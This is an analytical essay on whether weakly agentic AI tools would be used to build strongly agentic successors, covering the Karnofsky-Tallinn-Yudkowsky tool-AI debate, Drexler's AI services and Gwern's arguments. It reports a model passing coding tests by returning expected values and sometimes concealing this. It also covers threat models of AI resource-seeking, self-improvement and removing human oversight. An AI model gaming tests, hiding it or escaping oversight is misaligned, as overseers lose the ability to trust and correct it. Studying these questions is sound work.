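# Weakly agentic AI systems used to build strongly agentic successors

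## Tools, agents and the argument that agency is only postponed

An AI system is agentic to the extent that it chooses and carries out its own actions to reach a goal. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe concern strongly agentic systems, which keep goals for long periods, make plans and act on them. Some people doubt the danger because they think the first very powerful systems may instead be tools that only answer questions and draft designs. Others reply that people would use such tools to speed up AI research, which would lead to agents, so the tools would only postpone the danger.

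A tool AI, such as a translation program, returns information, predictions or designs on request and leaves action to its users. An agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. For example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi names a destination, and the car picks the route, the lane and when to brake. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the calculator as a narrow example of an oracle that already outperforms people.

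The word "oracle" describes only a system's output. Internally, an oracle may be a plain tool or an agent whose only available action is to answer. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that a chatbot in lasting contact with the world is already a limited kind of agent that can act only through text. Even a system whose only goal was to minimise its prediction errors would have some incentive to steer its users towards questions with predictable answers. This point is theoretical, and it applies most strongly where training rewards a system for what happens after it has answered.

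### Agency by degrees

Most real systems fall somewhere between the translation program and the taxi. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and drew four scales out of them, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is causal effect on the surroundings, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals that a system has to put in order and balance against each other. Generality is breadth of tasks. Their scores for four systems were:

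| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chooses its moves without help, but they change nothing beyond the board. ChatGPT-3.5 handles many more kinds of task but depends on a person to start each one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model with access to a browser and other software, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. The two models come from different companies and different years, so access to tools may not explain the whole difference. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that adding tools, memory or better reasoning can shift the profile of the same underlying model. How agentic a system is therefore depends partly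 on the software people put around it, which costs far less than training a new model.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses a somewhat different list: how little the designers specify the method, how directly the system affects the world, how much it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. Planning matters most for the risk of catastrophe. A system is weakly agentic if it pursues goals only briefly, within a narrow task, or under step-by-step human direction. It is strongly agentic if it pursues goals across many situations and long periods, using plans it makes itself.

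*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and rates them on five levels of autonomy, from level 1, where the user makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only watches. A single chat product can operate at level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from level 3 to 5 when someone asks it for a long piece of research. In business software, office staff assemble an agent by hand on a visual canvas, and 8 of the 13 business platforms offer AI help with this at level 1 or 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved. So weakly agentic assistants help to make things more agentic than themselves. However, this work is a long way from AI research, and level 5 is not the same as strong agency, since an agent that files invoices unsupervised all year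 may never make a plan.

How much agency a system shows also depends on how much its users allow. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that the longest unattended runs of its programming agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

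### How developers train a predictor and then an agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. A network trained on text learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). It assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next and receives a penalty of −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Over weeks or months, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the penalty. The result is a text predictor, which is much closer to a tool than to an agent.

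Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check gives the attempt a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In programming, this training score, or reward, can be as simple as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

The effect of training depends heavily on the length of the attempt being scored. Scoring single answers improves single answers, while giving a single score at the end of two hundred steps of opening files, running code and repairing errors favours whatever habits of planning and persistence lead to a good result. Developers then add scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory, a web browser and other means of acting over many steps. Turning a predictor into an agent thus takes tasks, a scoring rule, computing power and scaffolding.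 People can supply these, and other AI systems can supply them in part.

### The agency premise and Grace's pseudo-agents

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reduces the usual argument for an existential catastrophe to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems will be able to take control of the future. The first claim, that advanced systems will be strongly agentic, is the agency premise. Without it the argument is much weaker, because a system with no goals cannot aim at a terrible outcome, although people can still misuse it.

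Grace doubts the premise because "goal-directed" can describe very different machines. One is the utility maximiser, which ranks all outcomes by a single utility function and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs. For many such functions, the machine has reason to seek control of nearly everything, because almost any resource is somewhat useful for almost any goal. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they become rivals for energy.

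No physical system can do the computation that true maximisation requires, so Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for real systems that push towards goals, including people. She arranges them along a rough spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a thermostat that also works the windows is further along. Much further along is a system that would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Weak pseudo-agents make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or altering themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a house-tidying robot made of an enormous list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway.

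Grace argues that economic pressure may favour weakly agentic systems. Customers want some goal-directedness because it saves them the work of deciding what to do next. But a maximiser with a slightly wrong objective harms its owner as well as others, so the most profitable design probably has an intermediate degree of agency. Grace notes that employers, too, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. She adds that the market would still produce more agency than is good for society, because part of the damage falls on outsiders.

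This is persuasive when a designer can list the routes to success beforehand. It is less persuasive for goals that nobody has yet reached, which are common in AI research, because reaching them means finding a route that no designer has listed. A system can also be strongly agentic without the maximising zeal that, in Grace's analysis, makes most goals deadly. She pictures an AI system that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible, using strategic plans and business forecasts, but has no tendency to step outside that role.

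### The deferral argument

The deferral argument grants that the first powerful systems may be tools. It goes back to a dispute of 2011 and 2012 over whether advanced AI could work like Google Maps, and its steps are these:

1. The first transformative AI systems, meaning those that change science and the economy profoundly, are tool-like.
2. They are good enough to speed up AI research.
3. Someone with access to them wants strongly agentic systems.
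4. Nothing stops that person or organisation.
5. So strongly agentic systems arrive anyway, as successors of the tools.

A successor is an AI system whose design, training data or training process came partly from an earlier system. The window is the time between the arrival of very useful tools and the arrival of strongly agentic systems. The steps contain no dates, so step 5 would be true whether the window lasted a month or thirty years, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone hoping to use that time.

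Step 3 is about people, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about training, that tools turn into agents by themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, makes this stronger claim. It argues that models become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem and, by users' accounts, sometimes concealed this. The case shows that training for a score can produce behavior that nobody requested, but it is poor evidence of strong agency, because a model can cheat on a test without having any goal that lasts beyond the test.

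The deferral argument requires only the weaker claim that people use tools to build agents. In the discussion under the forum post *AGI isn't just a technology*, one participant says that a language model with no goals can become an agent with a little time and human effort, though the change is neither instant nor automatic. The If Anyone Builds It page gives a close example, in which two OpenAI researchers announced in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. Because they started with an agent, this is not strictly a case of a tool leading to an agent.

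A tool's answer could also contain an agent. Suppose a user asks a very capable tool for the program that would run a company best. That program may well be an agent. The tool has returned a design on request, but a user who runs the code starts an agent, perhaps without realising it. Strongly agentic systems could then arrive without anyone setting out to make one, so step 5 could hold where step 3 fails.

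### Four ways the argument can fail

The argument that agency is only postponed fails if tools cannot do the research needed to build agents, if nobody wants the agents, if developers build them by safer methods, or if someone prevents them from being built.

Whether tools can do the research depends on what research consists of. Writing code and suggesting experiments look like work for a tool. Choosing a line of inquiry and keeping to it for months looks more like work for a strong agent. If AI research cannot go much faster without that, tools alone would leave it at a human pace. Genewein and colleagues expect large numbers of artificial researchers to make up for a good deal of this. Citing earlier work by Bloom and colleagues, they say that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Once artificial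 researchers match human ones, increasing their number 20-fold would take hours on existing hardware, or weeks if more had to be installed first. But this would speed up only the thinking, because experiments take time and computing power however many copies propose them.

There is clearly demand for some kind of agent. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues indexed, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025, and they cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with AI agents. Genewein and colleagues see constant pressure towards autonomy because human feedback is slow and expensive. But the index also fits Grace's expectation of a middling level of agency. Business agents tend to have a restricted set of actions, and several browser agents ask for approval before a login or a payment. Grace also suspects that people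 with good tools could nearly match agents on large tasks that aren't urgent, such as advanced science, where the delay of consulting a tool matters little. That would weaken the incentive to build agents, but it would take only one well-equipped laboratory to build them, and *AGI isn't just a technology* calls it implausible that everyone will stop short of doing so.

With safer methods, step 5 could still hold without leading to catastrophe. Researchers might use the tools to find faults in a successor before release, or to design training that does not reward cheating. They might also settle for something like Grace's Walmart system, which is strategic but confined to its role. This works only if the tools help safety research about as much as they help agent-building, and the deferral argument does not establish whether they will.

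Preventive measures target step 4. Genewein and colleagues think deliberate slowdown, out of foresight or after an accident, could plausibly limit AI progress, and they point to licensing rules tied to computing power and compulsory tests before release. They doubt it would reach far, because anyone who slows down alone falls behind competitors, and they call harmonised international standards an elusive and perhaps unrealistic target. Prevention would also get harder over time. By their conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that now costs $1 billion would cost roughly $15,000 in eight years. Rules would then have to cover almost anyone with a small research budget, rather than a handful of companies.

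## The "Google Maps AGI" dispute of 2011 and 2012

The deferral argument grew out of a disagreement about the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that expected advanced AI to be dangerous and hoped to work out a safe, or "Friendly", design beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had doubts about the institute. On 10 May 2011 he discussed it by telephone with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) reproduces the call and the emails that followed until 24 June.

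They were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tallinn eventually defined as AI that does every intellectual task, including programming, better than the best human teams. The institute assumed that an AGI would act on goals. Karnofsky asked why an AGI could not just calculate the consequences of possible actions and report them. Amodei separately doubted the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI, which he thought were so vague that they might not apply to whatever happened.

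### A program that only reports

Karnofsky thought prediction might advance the way arithmetic had. Once people worked out how to make a machine calculate, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. In the case of prediction, researchers would find out how people turn data into predictions, then run the same method on faster hardware with more data. People would use the result like Google Maps, which shows a route to a destination and offers another if the user adds a constraint. Google Maps does not drive the car, and Karnofsky thought that connecting the two was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

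On 18 May Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a program. In simpler notation it runs:

```
score = interpret(user_request)
best_value = -infinity
for action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
        best_value = value
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The function `interpret` turns the user's request into a scoring rule, and Karnofsky assumed that it would interpret a speaker's meaning about as well as a person does. `possible_actions` and `data` are fixed, so the program never collects more information. `predict` estimates an action's consequences, and `score` rates them by the user's wishes. `report` displays the highest-scoring action much as Google Maps displays a route, broken into parts, with predictions for different dates and assumptions. The program finds the action *a* that maximises *U*(*P*(*a*,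 *D*)), where *D* is the data, *P* the predictor and *U* the scoring rule, and prints it.

Karnofsky thought that only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and asked which function worried Tallinn. Tallinn said it was `predict`. To answer a very hard question, a powerful predictor might need more computing resources than it had, and Tallinn wanted to know what would stop it from taking them. Karnofsky thought `predict` was only a formula applied to data, and saw no more reason to expect it to interfere in the world than any other calculation. They never settled this, but the argument about successors does not depend on it, because even if a predictor has no side effects, its owners still decide how to use it.

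### The master program

Tallinn had set out three possibilities for an oracle of this kind on 13 May, and revised them two days later:

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then no more powerful than its makers, and there is no sudden leap in capability.
2. The oracle can predict those changes better than its developers can, and goes on to make them, gaining power as it does so.
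3. The oracle could work out improvements to itself but refrains, because it has no drive to make them or because some safeguard prevents it.

Karnofsky's program belongs under the third heading. Tallinn thought such a system was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. A different master program could query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would turn the restrained oracle into the self-improving one.

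Such a program needs only a few lines:

```
while not reached(goal, data):
    action = best_action(goal, data)
    result = carry_out(action)
    data = data + result
```

Here `best_action` is Karnofsky's whole program, except that its last line passes the answer to other software instead of displaying it. The loop is short because the predictor supplies the model of the world needed to choose between actions, while passing on the choice, recording the result and querying again take little code. Yet the loop makes two large changes. It removes the person who would have approved each action, and it lets each new query take account of what the last action did, so the system can correct its mistakes and keep working towards a goal. Whoever writes the loop needs a goal that software can measure and a way for the system to act, but does not need to understand the predictor.

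When asked whether this extension was trivial, Karnofsky replied that it probably was, though a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body. How strong an agent the same four lines make also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If one mistake ruins a 200-step job, a predictor that is right 99% of the time at each step will finish the job about 13% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time.

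### Early versions as programmers

Tallinn thought the self-improving system was more likely than the restrained oracle, since the easiest way to build a superintelligent program is to use its early versions to develop the later ones. He compared this with compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions, because programmers routinely use one version of a compiler to compile the next. Software teams are also always looking for programming talent, so he expected an AGI team to use its own half-finished system for programming. He pictured a long project with many rounds of revision, rather than someone writing down the finished algorithm and running it.

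Karnofsky accepted much of this. He was willing to bet that developers would use a budding AGI in any way that was clearly safe, including by asking it how to improve itself and considering its answers. But he could not imagine a system less intelligent than humans rewriting itself, unaided, until it was more intelligent than they were. Trial and error works for chess because a computer can simulate the game exactly. Improving general intelligence, he thought, would require either a perfect simulation of the world or a formal understanding of intelligence with which to judge each change. Evolution had developed the human method of prediction through millions of years of real-world trial and error, and a machine might need a similar effort to improve on it. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for survival, with clear thinking only a by-product, so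 a different kind of mind should find many easy improvements.

Tallinn pointed out on 21 June that an AGI might start an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, by programming *another* AGI, without improving itself. This makes much of the quarrel unimportant, because a safeguard that stops an oracle from editing its own code would not stop it from writing a new program in a separate file.

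The next day Tallinn agreed that Karnofsky's tool was possible, but said Karnofsky would have to show four things before using it to dismiss the institute's work. The tool would have to be overwhelmingly likely to be the first AGI, and very unlikely to be used, by accident or on purpose, to create another. Its predictor would have to be free of side effects, and no significant part of the institute's work could apply to the tool.

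The condition about creating another AGI turns the deferral argument into a burden of proof that is hard to meet if many people own such tools. If twenty owners each independently have a 95% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only about 36%.

On 24 June Tallinn tried to quantify the disagreement. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn's own estimate for all three claims together was below 10%, and probably below 1%. If each claim is equally likely given the ones before it, a total of 99% requires about 99.7% for each, while a total below 10% requires only that each is below about 46%. Karnofsky objected that any prediction can be rephrased as a long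 chain of conditions, and that the institute's own scenario looked to him like such a chain.

### Why owners might hold back

Karnofsky had three reasons to think that owners would not turn an AGI into an agent, one of which was fear. He wrote that even if he were greedy and unethical, the last thing he would want to do was let an AGI modify itself beyond recognition and act in the world, especially after hearing the institute's warnings. He also would not have trusted a theory of Friendliness to make this safe, however carefully people had checked it.

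Karnofsky also thought that the tool would be useful enough without self-modification. He expected an owner to ask first for medical advances or superweapons, which a system able to write a better general intelligence could probably already supply. He imagined having at least a week's head start on everyone else, which he thought was plenty of time to build an insurmountable lead. If he did try self-modification, he would have the system revise its predictor and calculate a plan for taking over the world, stopping as soon as a plan was fast and certain enough. The system would then show him the plan, so even an owner with this goal would not need an agent.

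Finally, the owner could use the tool to counter the danger. A team with such a system could gain control of the world's resources and stop the development of other AIs. Or it could ask the system the institute's questions and quickly learn everything the institute had found and far more. Karnofsky thought that even narrow AI, which excels only in some fields, might be enough for this, and gave the example of a "philosopher AI" that did only superhuman philosophy.

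These are good reasons if one owner gets a decisive tool well before anyone else. That owner has little to gain from an agent, and the problem of twenty owners disappears because the first one shuts the others down. The reasons weaken if several groups have tools of similar quality. Tallinn had described the competitive pressure in that case. Each group gains by improving its predictor and by cutting the time its system sits idle waiting for a person, so requiring human approval becomes a disadvantage. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch a system on would probably win.

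Tallinn considered whether teams with narrow AI might become powerful enough to delay or block true AGI, for instance through an all-controlling world government, and put the probability at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%." He thought narrow systems would leave their owners open to attack in whatever fields the systems handled badly. He also doubted that predicting a world full of intelligent agents was any easier than programming. If he was right, a tool that could control the world could usually write another AI too, so there would be little time in which people could use tools to prevent agents but not to build them.

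### The 2012 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012) made the case publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and advised against funding the institute. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both calculate the best action, and differ only in whether the program reports that action or carries it out. Since programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, Karnofsky argued that a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI.

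The essay also answers the argument from successors. Developers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produced a new tool, so a successor need not be an agent. Karnofsky granted that someone might launch an agent anyway to outrun competitors. But he argued that anyone that careless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Modern proposals to halt development at the tool stage have the same aim. Readers soon responded in the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread about this part of the essay. One wrote that people can use tools to build agents, and another that the technology for a tool AGI would also be the technology for an agent AGI, and that demand for agents would be no lower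 than before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Most of the reply concerns whether the tool itself would be safe, but one argument bears directly on successors. It holds that a planner that beats humanity's best must be able to do original computer science and write its own code. The example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can predict exactly what a given series of turns will do, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No unaided human brain plans that well, so people studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that searches better than they do.

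This counts against Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool might design weapons and cures while being unable to improve AI. His program tries every possible action, which no computer could do for a serious problem, and the alternative is to invent clever ways of searching. However, a program that solves one puzzle is a long way from a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky noted that people managed it without modifying themselves. He gave good reason to think that a powerful tool could speed up AI research, but whether its owner would ask for an agent is a separate question.

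Yudkowsky's remarks on ordinary software come closer to that question. Computers reallocate their memory without human permission, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that getting human advice usually takes too many resources or adds too little. He also observed that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

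He also doubted that people could check a tool's work. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have no way to verify that the protein would fold as promised. A design for a successor would raise the same problem, and the owner might have to take the code on trust. (In Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, the worry is that a plan can be dangerous even when a person carries it out.)

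In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a test case: a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until they had repeatedly seen it produce safe policies, and only then automate more of the process. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's internal models need not contain any concept that people recognise. Karnofsky answered that nobody could read Google Maps' calculations either, yet its route display works. Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy and complained of "reference class tennis", in which everyone argues from a favourite precedent.

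### How the predictions fared

Karnofsky was the first to revise the forecast. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once suspected the tool-agent distinction was why so few AI experts shared the institute's worries, but had since concluded that no field of experts had studied the question. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, gives the technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results. Karnofsky still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

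The first widely useful general systems turned out to be closer to tools. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked whether people could now judge the accuracy of both sides' forecasts. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI, but added that people were already turning it into agents as fast as they could because of the economic value, as the essayist Gwern had predicted. West asked the question about four months after ChatGPT's release, so serious efforts to turn such tools into agents began within months of the first popular general tool.

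Tallinn's master program is now the usual way to build an agent. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where "tools" means software such as a web browser. Anthropic recommends simple while-loops that alternate between model calls and tool calls for testing how well agents use tools. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a programming agent with a core of about 100 lines. The core requests a command from the model, runs it and feeds back the result until the task is complete. In July 2025 the agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The maintainers of SWE-bench now compare language models by running them all in this loop, which makes sense only if most of an agent's ability comes from the model.

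That supports Tallinn's claim that the loop is trivial, with one qualification. Karnofsky had described a pure predictor, whereas developers have usually given the models in these loops expensive further training by reinforcement learning, often on the kind of work they do in the loop.

The institute's picture of the agent fared worse. It had expected a maximiser that takes its goal literally and to extremes, like the enchanted broom that floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. In the discussion of West's question, one participant doubted that a robot running a language model would behave this way, since ChatGPT already read most requests with common sense. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* traces the older picture to a time when people found it hard to imagine general intelligence in any other form. This supports Karnofsky's position on safety but not on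 successors, since an agent with common sense can still do AI research.

Karnofsky's prediction that fear would hold owners back has proved largely wrong. Companies now sell many agents, and Google's sister company Waymo has put self-driving cars on the road, though Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect one. As a precaution, some products ask for approval before a payment or a login. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has also changed his view of the people involved. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejects the idea that all developers want to slow down but feel forced to race, because some do not believe in the risks and others may accept them. No developer has had the decisive head start that much of his original case depended on. Amodei, who doubted in 2011 that there was a danger to avert, wrote in *The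 Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023.

Strong agency, the part of the dispute that matters most for catastrophe, is still harder to judge. The agents Willison describes work in loops with a stopping condition, usually toward a goal that a user has set. In July 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* still counted complex real-world tasks among the main gaps in AI's abilities. But by then experimenters were trying to measure that gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they had to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

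## Drexler's AI services: automating AI research without one general agent

Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about a single AGI and what its owner would let it do. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could become just as capable without one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described separate AI services, which he called comprehensive AI services, that together could do everything an AGI could, including AI research.

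A service performs a bounded task for a client, who may be a person or another program, using limited time and computing power. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superb translation program might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to translate a text and then stop. Some services can be agents with narrow tasks, such as the software that drives a car. Drexler saw no need for a general agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

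Drexler argues that if AI can eventually do any human task, it can do the tasks that make up AI research, because people do those now. By 2019, programs could tune the settings of a training run and search for better network designs. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

### One research cycle

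Drexler describes the parts in general terms. On a concrete job, such as halving the running cost of a translation system without making it worse, they might work like this:

1. An interface service discusses the request with the laboratory's staff, asks which languages matter most, and writes a specification with a budget and a deadline.
2. A design service takes the specification and a library of earlier results, and returns 40 candidate networks.
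3. A coding service writes a training program for each candidate.
4. A testing service trains a small version of each one for an hour, then records its running cost and its score on sentences that were not in the training data.
5. A judging service ranks the candidates. A separate critic looks for mistakes, such as test sentences that had leaked into the training data after all.
6. The staff read the ranking and the criticism and approve one design for full-scale training. All 40 results go into the library.

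Suppose the winning network needs little compute because it handles long sentences in a new way. Developers can build the same component into the coding service, which also has to read long texts, and the next cycle will run faster. AI has then improved AI without any service modifying itself. Each service starts when it receives a request and stops when it returns an answer, so the project's records are kept in the library and its goals are set by the staff. Evolutionary search systems, which alternate between proposing programs and scoring them, run a narrow version of the same cycle.

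### Agents on request

Drexler agrees that if AI services can develop any AI product on request, they can develop a general, self-modifying agent. He expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to achieve AGI. He therefore accepts the conclusion of the deferral argument, but disagrees about how dangerous the agents will be when they arrive.

Drexler first argues that the incentive to build general agents will be weak. A company that wants a spacecraft design can get it from AI services, and a general agent would have to contain all the same skills, which would make it harder to build and test. He also thinks that training for a bounded task discourages wider ambitions, since a system wastes computing power whenever it works on anything else. This argument is reasonable for translation but less reassuring for a task that rewards long-range planning,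 and Drexler says that the conditions under which combined services might start to behave like an agent need more study.

Developers would also have more ways to control services. They can withhold information from a service, erase its memory between jobs, have independent services criticise its work, and monitor which other services it calls on. In Drexler's example, a system for organising food production would be expected to consult services for preparing and delivering food, but a request to one that synthesises neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

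His last reason is that services can get the world ready for a general agent. If they reach a superhuman level before anyone builds one, people can use them to strengthen security and to study how to control agents.

In the discussion under a summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asked where this period of preparation would come from. He asked why someone wouldn't connect some services into an agent, or have them design one, as soon as that became possible. A chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a strong motive. Shah suggested that connecting bounded services would not produce anything with long-term aims. One service could think for an hour and return a plan, and another could carry out the next step. Dai answered that a plan for curing cancer could still involve deceiving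 anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded this, but thought the danger would be easier to deal with because people could look for it in the plan. However, the builder in Dai's scenario is in a hurry and has the plans sent straight to other machines, as in Tallinn's master program, but with services in place of the oracle.

Dai also worried that the services most useful for safety might need advanced general reasoning and so arrive late, after other services had already made the world more dangerous. Shah thought this seemed right. Drexler gives good reasons to expect services before agents, but much weaker ones to expect a long gap between them.

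### What it is worth to remove the human

The incentive to build agents may also be stronger than Drexler thought. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. The essay responds to Karnofsky's tool AI proposal, but its argument applies equally well to services whose work a person has to approve.

Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law. If one step takes a fraction *h* of a process's time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. Gwern's example is a trading program that owes half its delay to a human overseer, so improving the program can never make trading more than twice as fast.

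Suppose the research cycle above takes ten days, two of which go on human approval. Then *h* is 0.2, and even infinitely fast services would make the cycle only 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. The value of removing the approval depends on how fast the services already are:

| Speed of services | Cycle with approval | Cycle without approval | Gain from removing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 days | 8 days | 1.25 times |
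| 2 times faster | 6 days | 4 days | 1.5 times |
| 10 times faster | 2.8 days | 0.8 days | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.08 days | 0.08 days (about 2 hours) | 26 times |

The gain is 1 + *s*/4, so it grows without limit as the services improve. A laboratory that sees little reason to drop human approval today could later see a very strong one, even if its staff work as well as before.

The human step may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, people increasingly made the blunders that decided games, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. But research often lacks the clear result of a chess game, so people may remain useful judges of research for longer.

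The table also assumes that approval is the only step that cannot be sped up. If experiments on a fixed stock of computers take another three days of the ten, even infinitely fast services leave a five-day cycle. Removing approval then cuts the cycle to three days, which is only 1.67 times faster. Staff could also compromise by approving only some cycles. Without the experiment delay, if the services are 100 times faster and staff approve every tenth cycle, the average cycle takes 0.28 days, more than seven times faster than with approval every time.

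Drexler's more general answer is to separate taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. People who take part can delay the research, but people who set objectives or watch for danger can work alongside it without holding it up. He would allow this arrangement for basic research, such as improving training algorithms, but keep people closely involved when a system is going to act in the world. However, monitoring can fall behind. If services are 100 times faster and there is no approval step, someone who needs two days to study a result will object 25 cycles too late.

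Even so, Amdahl's law supports a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. It gives a laboratory a reason to let the six steps run unattended, which would make the whole arrangement more autonomous, but not to replace them with one system that has long-term goals.

### Choosing what to learn

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning and reasoning involve many choices. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to study next. It can also choose the design of another network, or run an experiment to get data that nobody has collected.

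Such choices can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the change to within 0.001. If it can choose which points are labelled, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten labels. Gwern also cites AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in the human games.

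This shows that choosing one's own data can be very valuable, but most of the examples involve little agency. A system picking its next training image has a small set of options and gets a quick result. Drexler and Gwern cite some of the same research, including 2017 work by Barret Zoph and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs. Drexler treats this search as a service that automates a bounded part of research, while Gwern counts it as evidence for agents. Both descriptions fit, since the search chooses its own experiments but stops when it has found a design.

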